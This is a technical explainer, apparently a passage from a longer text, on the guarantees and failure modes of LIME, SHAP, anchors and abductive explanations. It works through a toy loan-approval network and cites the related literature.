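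That analysis measured distance between numerical values, whereas the standard software counts how many features have left their bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) covers the standard version and any bounded model. When the model is linear, the kernel width has no effect on LIME's coefficients, but the number of bins does. With training data spread evenly between −10 and 10 and an input near the middle, changing from four bins to five moved every coefficient close to zero. This happens because each coefficient compares the average value in the input's bin with the average in the other bins, and the two are equal when the input is in the central bin. For a nonlinear model trained on data about wines, some coefficients changed sign as the width varied. Very small widths send all coefficients to zero, so Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large ones and consider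 the default satisfactory.

Binning also means two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If the training data for the example network were spread evenly, the top bin for x₃ would run from 0.75 to 1. The network approves (1, 1, 0.8) and refuses (1, 1, 1), yet Tabular LIME would explain both outputs with the same three coefficients.

### How many samples LIME needs

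The theorem for the standard software gives a number of samples sufficient to bring the coefficients within a chosen distance of their limit. For ten features, four bins, outputs between −1 and 1, the default width and 95% confidence, that number exceeds 10¹⁸, while the software draws 5,000 samples by default. In the experiments of Garreau and von Luxburg, averages over a hundred repetitions with 5,000 samples matched the predicted limits well, so the bound is far too pessimistic for ordinary use, but it gives no usable guarantee for a particular explanation. *GLIME* (2023) proves a similar bound for LIME on present-or-absent features, where the sufficient number of samples grows exponentially with the number of features and also as the kernel narrows.

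Running LIME several times with fresh samples tests whether the number of samples, N, is large enough. If the top features change between runs, N is too small. Agreement between runs shows that the estimate is stable, but it may only reflect the effect of switching a feature off.

### Shapley values

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, replaces LIME's adjustable weighting with one derived from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who produced it together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose daily profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work. In an explanation, the players are the features and v(S) is the network's output when only the features in S are known. The score of feature i is

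φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the score is the average contribution of feature i over every order in which one could reveal the features.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that, for a fixed v, these are the only additive scores with three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores to sum to the output minus v(∅), which is the completeness axiom with an average output in place of the output at one baseline. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature absent from the original input. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before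 to every combination, the feature's score does not fall. LIME with its usual weights violates local accuracy or consistency, and the 0.75 in the table above is a violation of local accuracy.

### Exact scores for the example network

The uniqueness proof does not determine v. A common choice is to keep the features in S at their input values and average the output over values of the other features drawn from background data. For the example, let the background features be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

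We need only two averages to compute every v(S). When x₁ and x₂ are both random, min(1, x₁ + x₂) is below 1 only on the triangle where x₁ + x₂ < 1, and the gap there is 1 − x₁ − x₂. The average gap is the volume of a pyramid with base area 1/2 and height 1, which is 1/6, so the average of the minimum is 5/6. When x₃ is random, it exceeds 0.96 in 4% of cases. In those cases the penalty is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5, so the overall average penalty is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02.

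| Features kept at (1, 1, 0) | Average output v |
|---|---|
| none | 5/6 − 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.313 |
| x₁ only, or x₂ only | 1 − 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.480 |
| x₃ only | 5/6 − 0.5 = 0.333 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.480 |
| x₁ and x₃, or x₂ and x₃ | 0.500 |
| all three | 0.500 |

Feature 1 adds 1/6 if x₂ is unknown and nothing if x₂ is known. Feature 1 comes before feature 2 in half of the orderings, so its score is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, or about 0.083. Feature 2 gets the same score. Feature 3 adds 0.02 whatever else is known. The scores are therefore about (0.083, 0.083, 0.020), and they sum to 0.187, which is 0.5 − 0.313.

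The score of x₃ is about a quarter of either of the others, although x₃ is the only feature that can reverse the decision on its own. The score measures how much the applicant gained by having no debt, compared with an average applicant. That gain is small because 96% of the background applicants suffer no debt penalty either. A reader who concluded from the score of 0.020 that debt hardly matters to this network would be badly wrong about applicants whose debt is near the top of the range.

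### Two ways of removing a feature

Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of v as often the most consequential decision in Shapley-based attribution. The averages above are interventional, which means that the features outside S keep their ordinary distribution whatever the values in S:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional version averages only over inputs that agree with x on S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

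The interventional and conditional scores coincide when the features are independent, as in the uniform background. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how they differ when the features are dependent. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and let both features be 0 or 1 with equal probability but always equal to each other. For the input (1, 1), the interventional scores are (0.5, 0), because fixing x₂ has no effect on f. The conditional scores are (0.25, 0.25), because if x₂ is 1, x₁ must also be 1. So x₂ gets half the credit even though f doesn't depend on it. This doesn't contradict the axioms, because they apply to v, and the conditional v does depend on x₂.

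Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional averages as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional averages are the right definition, because a program's inputs cause its output, so measuring an input's influence means setting it to a value and leaving the others unchanged.

However, this can create inputs that never occur, such as a very tall person with a very low weight, and the network's output for them may be meaningless. Sarpong and Commey report Aas, Jullum and Løland's view that highly correlated features can therefore receive implausibly large scores. Conditional scores avoid such inputs, but they spread credit over correlated features. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. The index still ranked as important under conditional scores because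 it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right version depends on the purpose. Interventional scores are better for finding out which inputs a network responds to, because they assign zero to any input the network ignores. Conditional scores are more useful for checking whether a model tracks a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, through correlated features.

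### Kernel SHAP

Computing every v(S) is out of the question for most networks, since 30 features already have more than a billion subsets. Kernel SHAP estimates the scores by the same kind of weighted regression as LIME. Lundberg and Lee found the weights for which the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For a subset of size s out of n features, the weight is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

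where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the linear model to match v there and so ensures local accuracy. With ten features, a subset of size 1 or 9 has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of size 5 about 0.0014. Kernel SHAP thus favours subsets that keep almost nothing as well as those that keep almost everything, whereas LIME's kernel favours only the latter.

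The regression result is exact when all subsets are included. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples subsets at random and averages over a limited number of background inputs instead of the full background distribution. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) writes the estimate as a function of both samples and defines its error as the distance from the value it approaches as the samples grow.

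### Errors that more samples reduce

*Shapley Values* (2025) restates that the estimate from sampled subsets converges to the exact scores, and compares the two at various sample sizes in a three-feature case. It also studies paired sampling, which draws each subset together with its complement.

Recent papers have made progress on how many evaluations of v are enough. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which chooses subsets according to how strongly they can influence the regression. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) splits the error of such estimators into a leading term and a remainder, and bounds the remainder for any finite sample, for both Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP. For Leverage SHAP, the bound implies that n·log n evaluations are enough, up to constants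 and one more logarithmic factor. For n = 100 features, n·log n is about 460, while the number of subsets is above 10³⁰.

These bounds are on the number of evaluations of v, and each evaluation is an average over background inputs. A small background sample estimates rare but severe effects worst. In the example, even if Kernel SHAP used every subset, its score for x₃ would equal the average penalty among the sampled background inputs. With ten background inputs, the chance that none has x₃ above 0.96 is 0.96¹⁰, about 66%, and the score is then exactly zero. With 100 inputs, the standard error is 0.011, more than half the true value of 0.020. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 takes about 10,000 inputs.

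Conditional scores have a further source of error because the conditional distributions must be estimated. Chen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in a dataset will have a height of exactly 5.879 feet, so averaging over exact matches leaves very few cases, perhaps only the person in question. The alternatives are to accept near matches, assume a distribution such as the Gaussian, or train another model to estimate the averages. All of these are generally biased, and the bias is hard to measure because the true conditional averages are unknown outside artificial examples. Sampling more subsets does not reduce this bias. Interventional averages over randomly drawn background inputs do not have it.

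*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) estimates SHAP scores for the underlying relation between features and outcome, rather than for a particular network. That relation has to be learned from data, and the error bound includes a penalty for errors in the learned relation. A tight bound would show that the estimated scores are close to the true scores for the underlying relation, but not that they describe a network that had learned the relation badly.

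### A choice that more samples leave untouched

Every error bound above applies to the distance between an estimate and its limit, and that limit depends on the background distribution. Suppose the bank compares the applicant only with people whose debt is spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The average penalty is now 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, so the exact scores are (0.083, 0.083, 0.2), which makes debt the most important feature instead of the least. With the single baseline (0, 0, 0), the exact Shapley scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0). All these scores are correct and have no sampling error, but they explain the same approval relative to different backgrounds.

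A confidence interval around a SHAP score therefore covers only the randomness of the draws, not all the uncertainty in the explanation. Readers also cannot fully interpret the scores unless the report gives the background data. In addition, someone can deliberately build a model so that explainers that rely on sampled inputs make it look harmless. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists this vulnerability among the known problems of such explanations.

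### Where gradients and perturbations meet

For a linear function with weights wᵢ, replacing xᵢ by a baseline x′ᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so occlusion and the gradient carry the same information. He and Mishne prove that in linear graph networks, the effect of deleting an edge in one layer equals the gradient for that edge. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) covers networks of any shape. It compares SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, with C-LIME, a simplified LIME. C-LIME draws samples a from a normal distribution centred on the input, with covariance matrix Σ, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs f(a). It omits LIME's bins, distance weights and limit on the number of features.

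The slopes of a linear regression are, in the limit of many samples, Σ⁻¹·cov(a, f(a)). A result in statistics called Stein's lemma states that for normally distributed a,

cov(a, f(a)) = Σ · E[∇f(a)]

Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ shows that the regression slopes equal the average gradient, which SmoothGrad computes. The two methods therefore produce the same explanation in expectation, even though C-LIME doesn't use the network's internals.

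Agarwal and colleagues prove bounds on how many samples are enough for SmoothGrad and C-LIME to converge. With d features, the bound grows with log d for SmoothGrad and with d·log d for C-LIME. This makes sense because each gradient supplies d numbers, while each output supplies only one. On small networks trained on three datasets, the two explanations agreed from about 100 samples on, far below these bounds, and SmoothGrad was more stable than C-LIME at the same number of samples.

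Gradient-based and perturbation-based methods therefore differ more in the access they need than in what their scores mean. Users can estimate average gradients from the network's outputs alone, but if they have access to its internals, they can get the C-LIME explanation from gradients with less computation. The theorem does not cover standard Tabular LIME, whose bins cause the switched-off features that Garreau and von Luxburg found. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds a looser connection for images. When the model is smooth, LIME's coefficient for a patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

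C-LIME and SmoothGrad also share weaknesses. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, both return practically (0, 0, 0) for the example network at (1, 1, 0). With a standard deviation of 1, both converge to about (0.16, 0.16, −4.2). The large negative slope for x₃ reveals the veto, but only about 4% of the samples used to estimate it would be valid inputs.

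## What does an anchor promise?

LIME and SHAP summarise sampled variations of an input as one number per feature. An anchor summarises them as a rule, with a claim about how often the decision stays the same when the rule holds. Let f(x) be the network's decision on the input x, and let D be the perturbation distribution, from which the explainer draws variations z of x. A rule A is a list of conditions that x satisfies, such as "age between 28 and 37" or "the word 'not' is present". Its precision is

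precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A )

and its coverage is the probability that a variation drawn from D satisfies A. The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a chosen threshold τ. A rule that fixes every feature at its exact value has a precision of 1 but applies to almost nothing else, so the aim is to find the rule with the largest coverage among those that are precise enough.

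### From Hoeffding bounds to a bandit search

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, looked for the shortest rule with a precision of at least 1 − ε. Their method built the rule greedily, adding at each step the condition that raised precision most. To decide when one condition was better than the rest, it used Hoeffding bounds, which limit how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true average.

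A greedy search can't undo a bad choice, and the shortest rule isn't always the one with the largest coverage. The 2018 algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues therefore uses a beam search, which keeps several rules alive at once:

1. Start with the empty rule, which every input satisfies.
2. Extend each surviving rule by one condition in every possible way. Discard any result whose coverage does not exceed that of the best anchor found so far, since further conditions can only lower it.
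3. Estimate the precision of the remaining candidates and keep the B best (B = 10 in the paper).
4. Test each of these against τ, and record a rule that passes if it has the largest coverage yet.
5. Return to step 2 until no candidates are left.

Step 3 could waste many runs of the network on poor candidates, so the algorithm treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines in few plays. It uses KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. When only one rule will be kept, each round samples from the current leader and from the rival with the highest upper bound. Sampling stops when the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε, which the paper sets to 0.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's.

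Step 4 separately tests whether a rule's interval lies above or below τ. If the interval contains τ, the algorithm draws more samples until it no longer does.

"KL" stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. Intervals based on it are much tighter than Hoeffding's when precision is close to 1, which is where anchors need them. Suppose 100 draws all give the original decision. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's lower bound on the precision is about 0.88, and the KL bound is about 0.97. To reach 0.95, Hoeffding's bound requires about 600 draws without a failure, and the KL bound requires only 59.

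### The guarantee and its conditions

The algorithm is designed to achieve P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ for one network, one input and one perturbation distribution D. Since δ limits how often unlucky draws lead it to accept a rule with precision below τ, a bank that explains 10,000 decisions at δ = 0.05 should expect up to 500 anchors to fall short of τ. The guarantee doesn't cover a retrained network or a different D. It also doesn't ensure the largest possible coverage, because the beam search may discard the best rule early.

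Precision is itself an average, so even an anchor that meets the threshold may fail for every member of some small group.

Software can weaken the guarantee further. By default, a widely used implementation from the company Seldon accepts a rule if its sample precision is at least τ and its lower bound exceeds τ − 0.05. Suppose τ = 0.95 and 98 of 100 draws keep the decision, which gives a lower bound of about 0.925. Seldon's implementation would accept the rule at once, while the 2018 test would continue sampling and need about 250 draws at the same rate to pass. Seldon's users therefore get something closer to a 95% assurance that precision is above 0.90.

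Even that is slightly optimistic, because the acceptance step reuses the samples that made the rule look good during the search and recomputes the same bound after each new batch of 100. A 95% bound is valid for a rule chosen beforehand and a fixed number of draws. Repeated checks give a poor rule more chances to pass, and with Seldon's default of one surviving rule per round, the acceptance step does not correct for this.

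### Anchors for the example network

Take the approved input (1, 1, 0) and let D draw each feature independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The precision of the empty rule is the probability that a random applicant is approved. Up to x₃ = 0.96, the network approves whenever x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which has probability 0.875. Between 0.96 and 0.98 the sum has to exceed a bar that rises from 0.5 to 1, and the approval rate averages 0.708. From 0.98 it is zero. Altogether,

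0.96 × 0.875 + 0.02 × 0.708 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.854

which is too low for a threshold of 0.95. Fixing x₁ = 1 holds the sum at its cap whatever x₂ is, so the network approves exactly when x₃ is below 0.98, and the precision is 0.98.

A uniform variable almost never equals exactly 1, so the rule "x₁ = 1" has zero coverage. Implementations avoid this by dividing the variable's range into bins, as Tabular LIME does. With four equal bins, the rule becomes "x₁ is at least 0.75", and its precision is still 0.98 to two decimals.

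| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.854 | 1 |
| x₁ ≥ 0.75 (or x₂ ≥ 0.75) | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| x₃ ≤ 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| x₁ ≥ 0.75 and x₂ ≥ 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.0625 |
| x₁ ≥ 0.75 and x₃ ≤ 0.25 | 1 | 0.0625 |

At τ = 0.95, the search normally accepts the rule on x₁ or the equivalent one on x₂. It then discards all rules with two conditions because their coverage is lower, so it never tests the combination of x₁ and x₃, which has no exceptions. The algorithm is designed to choose a rule with wide coverage and a few failures over a narrower one with none.

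The failures, however, fill the whole region where x₃ is 0.98 or more. An applicant with full income and a debt of 0.99 satisfies the rule and is certain to be refused. An automated reasoner could refute the rule with the single input (1, 1, 1).

Sampling can easily miss this slab. The chance that 100 independent draws all land outside it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, in which case the user sees a sample precision of 100%. But n draws without a failure only bound the failure rate at roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is p, all n draws succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 100 draws the bound is 3%, which is consistent with the true rate of 2%.

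A stricter threshold changes the anchor. At τ = 0.99, the rule on x₁ should fail, and the search should move on to the pair x₁ and x₃, which needs 299 clean draws to pass. At τ = 1, no rule can pass, because the lower bound stays below 1 however many clean draws there are.

The result also depends on D. If the bank's applicants have debts spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the rule "x₁ = 1" has a precision of only 0.8. If no applicant has a debt above 0.9, its precision is 1.

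### How the samplers work

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values of the features named in the rule and copy all the others from one randomly chosen row of a validation dataset. The copied values are therefore consistent with one another, but they may not be consistent with the kept values.

Binning can also leave an input without a valid anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule that matches x exactly is always a valid anchor, so their search must end with one. With bins, even the longest possible rule covers a box around x, and the decision may change inside the box. The example network approves (1, 1, 0.97), and for that input the rule "x₁ ≥ 0.75" has precision 0.98. Adding the condition "x₃ ≥ 0.75", which is also true of the input, lowers the precision to 0.92, because a larger share of the samples then falls near the veto. According to the user guide for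 Seldon's version of the method, sometimes no binned rule reaches the threshold, and the software then returns the best rule it has found anyway.

For images, the sampler uses the same kind of patches as LIME, but keeps the patches in the rule and covers the rest with another image. In an example from the 2018 paper, the anchor for "beagle" is several parts of the dog. The network still gives "beagle" a probability above 90% when the surroundings put the dog underwater or give it a human body. This shows that the network needs neither legs nor a plausible setting to recognise a beagle. But the anchor's precision is measured on such collages, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that this distribution is quite unrealistic.

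For text, the 2018 paper describes replacing words outside the rule with similar words of the same grammatical type, so that the sentences remain coherent. However, the code that its first author released replaces these words with the token "UNK" (for "unknown") by default, as *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) points out. The code can use a language model to fill the gaps, but it does not offer the paper's replacement scheme. Two anchors for the same review can therefore mean different things depending on the sampler, even if both have a reported precision of 0.95.

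### What can be proved about anchors for text

Lopardo and colleagues proved that the default sampler is equivalent to replacing each word outside the anchor independently with probability 1/2. A typical sample therefore still contains about half of those words, and the anchor's precision doesn't measure how the model behaves when all of them are missing.

An anchor can therefore omit a word that the classifier requires if the review repeats that word often enough. Consider a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor is {very, good}. If "very" occurs five times and the rule contains only "good", the decision changes only when the sampler replaces all five occurrences, which has probability 1/32, or about 3%. The precision of {good} is then about 97%, so "very" drops out of the explanation. With four occurrences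 the probability is 1/16, which exceeds the permitted 5%, so "very" stays. The official software behaved this way in 100 runs for each case, with some variation from sampling. A reader who took the shorter anchor to mean that "good" is enough for a positive review would be wrong about every review that contains "good" but not "very".

Their other theorems are more reassuring. Words that the classifier ignores never appear in the anchor. For a linear classifier, the anchor includes only words that count in favour of the decision, and takes them in order of their coefficient multiplied by their inverse document frequency, a weight that is larger for words found in fewer documents. This second result holds approximately, for documents with many distinct words and anchors no longer than half the document.

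All these theorems describe an idealised algorithm that examines every possible rule, and they assume a classifier that uses only weighted word counts. The results about ignored words and linear classifiers also assume that precision is known exactly. When precision is estimated, an ignored word can appear in an anchor. Lopardo and colleagues give a number of samples that makes the estimates accurate enough for the idealised result to hold, but for a 100-word review their bound is about 234,000 samples per rule.

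They also compared real anchors with the predicted words on three collections of reviews. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. For a logistic classifier, the average ranged from 0.32 to 0.69. It rose to between 0.59 and 0.82 for reviews that the classifier labelled positive with a probability below 0.75. When a classifier is very confident, many different short rules pass the test, and the software picks among them more or less at random.

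For neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, Lopardo and colleagues replaced the linear coefficients with the partial derivatives of the network's output. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76, and between 0.68 and 0.83 for the least confident predictions. So anchors often pick the words that a gradient method would rank highest after reweighting. This has been shown only by experiment and not proved, but it makes sense because a network is roughly linear over small changes.

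### Precision on other data

Users will usually want to apply an anchor to new inputs, which may not resemble samples from D. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines the sufficiency of an explanation as the probability that another input to which it applies gets the same decision. For an anchor, this is its precision computed over the distribution of inputs met in practice instead of D.

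For tables, an anchor's precision on real data can be close to the precision requested. Ribeiro and colleagues applied anchors to held-out rows from three datasets, about income, reoffending and loans. For neural networks, the average precision was 95.6%, 93.4% and 96.7%, near the 95% they had requested, though the anchors covered an average of only 7.6%, 1.1% and 16.6% of the test rows. The close agreement in precision is unsurprising here because the sampler had copied its values from real rows of the same datasets.

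Anchors did worse on text. Dasgupta and colleagues estimated their sufficiency at 0.61 on a linear classifier of film reviews, compared with 0.48 for highlighting the first word of each review. The true figure for anchors is probably higher, because the estimator scores an explanation zero if it applies to no other review in the sample. Still, high precision under masking gives little assurance about a new review, because a new review isn't just the old one with some words masked.

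*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest errors for anchors. Its own method draws labelled samples and gives them to a constraint solver, which looks for the rule of at most k conditions that misclassifies the fewest samples. The paper compares this method with anchors on neural networks trained on 25 tabular datasets. With k = 5, the average share of random inputs that satisfied an anchor's rule but got a different decision ranged from 0.28 to 0.97 across the datasets. For the solver's rules, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.66 and was lower than for anchors on every dataset. The solver often used its full limit of 60 seconds, while anchors took less than a second.

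Two things help explain why a method that aims at high precision had an error of 0.97. Koriche and colleagues report that the anchor's rule sometimes predicted a different class from the one the network had assigned to x, in which case the rule wasn't explaining the decision at all. Their test distribution also puts anchors at a disadvantage. They split each numerical attribute into three intervals, turned these into yes-or-no features and set every feature by a coin flip. With four such attributes, only (3/8)⁴, or about 2%, of the random inputs place every attribute in exactly one interval. The experiment therefore shows that anchors can fail badly away from the distribution used to find them, but it doesn't estimate how often they fail on real data.

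The solver's rules also have a statistical guarantee. With enough samples, there is a high probability that their error in imitating the network, averaged over inputs, is at most slightly above the smallest error of any rule of the same length. Koriche and colleagues stress that this holds only on average and can fail for a particular input.

### Faster anchors

Anchors take a long time to compute when each run of the model is slow. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation for the language model Llama 3 8B on a sentiment task. Their method stores a short, imprecise rule from each search that starts from scratch. For a new input, it takes the rule stored for the most similar earlier input and replaces each feature with its closest match in the new one. For example, "best" might become "nice". It then adds conditions until the rule passes the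 usual precision test.

This cut the average time for Llama to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%. The gains were smaller for the other models, at about 1.7 to 2.1 times for tree ensembles, a small neural network and an image classifier, and 2.9 and 4.6 times on two text tasks for Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model. A poorly matched stored rule shouldn't affect the guarantee, because the new rule still has to pass the test, but it can leave unnecessary conditions in the new rule. The average rule length for Llama rose from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

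However, Yu and colleagues set δ = 0.6 for both the old and the new method, whereas the 2018 paper used 0.05. The guarantee then holds with a probability of only 40%. Under the simplest form of the KL bound, ten clean draws would be enough to accept a rule at τ = 0.95, compared with 59 at δ = 0.05. The speed comparison is fair because both methods use the same setting, but neither gives the assurance described in the 2018 paper.

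### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) also look for small sets of features that preserve a decision in *What made you do this?*, but they don't estimate a probability. They replace all features outside the set with fixed values, normally the averages in the data, and run the model once on the result. If the decision's score stays above its threshold, the set counts as sufficient. They considered drawing replacement values at random but preferred averages, which require less computation and give the same answer every time.

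The algorithm finds a sufficient input subset, or SIS, by masking features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose masking lowers the score least. It then restores features in reverse order until the score passes the threshold again. It sets that subset aside and repeats the search on the remaining features until they no longer support the decision. Carter and colleagues prove that when everything outside a subset is masked, masking any one of its features as well loses the decision. They also prove that masking all the subsets together loses it. Both results are exact statements about particular masked inputs, with no sampling error.

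On the example network with uniform data, the average applicant is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whom the network approves. The method then returns nothing, because it treats approval as a default that needs no explanation. With zeros as the replacement values, it returns two subsets, {x₁} and {x₂}. Every input it tests has x₃ = 0, so it cannot detect the veto.

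## What does an abductive explanation prove?

An abductive explanation must preserve the decision for every combination of values that the other features can take. A sufficient input subset only has to preserve it for one set of replacement values, which left the veto in the example network undetected.

### From abduction to prime implicants

An abduction problem in logic consists of a background theory, a set of possible hypotheses and an observation. A subset of the hypotheses explains the observation if it is consistent with the theory and, together with the theory, entails the observation. For example, someone who knows that rain wets grass can explain wet grass by supposing that it rained. The hypotheses must be consistent with the theory because a contradiction entails every statement, and so would explain any observation.

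Ignatiev and colleagues explain a network's decision by treating the constraints that describe the network as the theory and the input's feature values as the hypotheses. They don't need to check for contradictions, because the input satisfies all the hypotheses and constraints. The name "abductive" therefore fits the form of the problem, but someone explaining wet grass has to guess the cause, which might be a sprinkler, whereas the network's input is already known. The explanation only has to identify which of the input's values are enough to entail the decision.

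Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) had already described the same notion, which they called a PI-explanation, in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. They studied classifiers that compute the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold. If the features are all yes-or-no, the decisions of such a classifier can be written as a logical formula. An implicant of a formula is a combination of feature values that makes the formula true whatever the other features are. It is a prime implicant if no smaller part of it is also an implicant. A PI-explanation of a decision is a prime implicant made up of values from the input.

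Their example is a classifier for university admissions with four features: work experience, a first application, a pass in the entrance exam and good grades. It admits a student who has all four, and this decision has three PI-explanations:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and an exam pass
- a first application, an exam pass and good grades

Anyone with work experience and good grades gets in, for instance, whatever the other two features are.

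*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the formal approach to these two research teams, one of which included its author, Marques-Silva. Shih and colleagues first compiled the whole classifier into a decision diagram, which can become exponentially large. Ignatiev and colleagues instead queried a reasoner one question at a time, which let them apply the idea to neural networks. Many later papers use a third name, "sufficient reason", which *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) equates with the PI-explanation.

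Both teams explained why a classifier labelled the same member of the US Congress a Republican based on 16 votes. The Bayesian classifier's decision had 30 explanations, the shortest containing nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four small neural networks on the same records and found explanations of three to five votes. They suggest that the networks may generalise better than the Bayesian classifier, but a short explanation shows only that a few votes were enough to determine this decision, not that the network is more accurate.

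### Why one query per feature is enough

Let f(x) be the decision on the input x, and let Ω be the perturbation domain, the set of inputs that the proof has to cover. A set S of features is sufficient if

for every z in Ω: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) calls any sufficient set, minimal or not, a weak abductive explanation.

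Sufficiency is monotone, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. Any input that agrees with x on the larger set also agrees with x on the smaller one, so it gets the same decision as x. Adding a condition to an anchor, however, can lower its precision. For the input (1, 1, 0.97), adding a condition on x₃ lowered the precision from 0.98 to 0.92.

Monotonicity makes minimality easy to check. A sufficient set of 20 features is minimal if none of the 20 subsets formed by removing one feature is sufficient. The million or so smaller subsets need no test, because if one of them were sufficient, adding features back until only one was missing would give a sufficient set of 19.

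The deletion algorithm makes use of this:

1. Start with all the features, which are trivially sufficient.
2. Choose a feature that has not had its turn, and ask the reasoner whether the current set would still be sufficient without it. The reasoner looks for an input in Ω that agrees with x on the remaining features but gets a different decision.
3. If no such input exists, drop the feature. Otherwise keep it for good.
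4. Go back to step 2 until every feature has had a turn.

The algorithm never needs to reconsider a feature it has kept. It kept the feature because the set at that point was insufficient without it. The final set is a subset of that one, so by monotonicity it is also insufficient without the feature. The algorithm therefore needs one query per feature, or n queries for n features.

For the example network and the approved input (1, 1, 0), let Ω be the whole cube, in which every feature runs from 0 to 1. There are only eight sets of features to consider.

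| Features held at their values | A refused input | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | no |
| x₁ | (1, 1, 1) | no |
| x₂ | (1, 1, 1) | no |
| x₃ | (0, 0, 0) | no |
| x₁ and x₂ | (1, 1, 1) | no |
| x₁ and x₃ | none exists | yes |
| x₂ and x₃ | none exists | yes |
| all three | none exists | yes |

When x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 and there is no debt penalty, so g = 0.5 for every value of x₂. The same holds with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The abductive explanations are therefore {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}.

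The deletion algorithm finds only one of them, and the order of the features determines which:

- In the order x₁, x₂, x₃, it drops x₁, because {x₂, x₃} is sufficient. It then keeps x₂, because {x₃} alone allows (0, 0, 0), and keeps x₃, because {x₂} alone allows (1, 1, 1). The result is {x₂, x₃}.
- In the order x₂, x₁, x₃, it drops x₂ and keeps the other two features for the same reasons. The result is {x₁, x₃}.

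An applicant might therefore hear that the approval rested on income and low debt, or on savings and low debt. Both statements are proven, and which one the applicant hears depends only on the order in which the program went through the features.

The explanation can depend on the order in which the algorithm tests the pixels of an image. Ignatiev and colleagues explained the decisions of small networks trained to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. When the algorithm went through the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it discarded the top of the image and kept the bottom. They concede that such an explanation is logically correct but gives the user no reasonable hint of why the network classified the image as that digit. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, led to different explanations.

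*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) chooses the order by altering each pixel on its own and measuring the change in the network's confidence, then tries to drop the least sensitive pixels first. In tests on handwritten digits that let each pixel change by at most 5%, explanations averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. The proof is equally strong in either order, but a heuristic score much like occlusion determines which of the proven sets the user sees.

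### Minimal and minimum explanations

A minimal explanation is not always the smallest one. In the admissions example, all three explanations are minimal, but only the pair of work experience and good grades is the smallest. The deletion algorithm may return any of the three.

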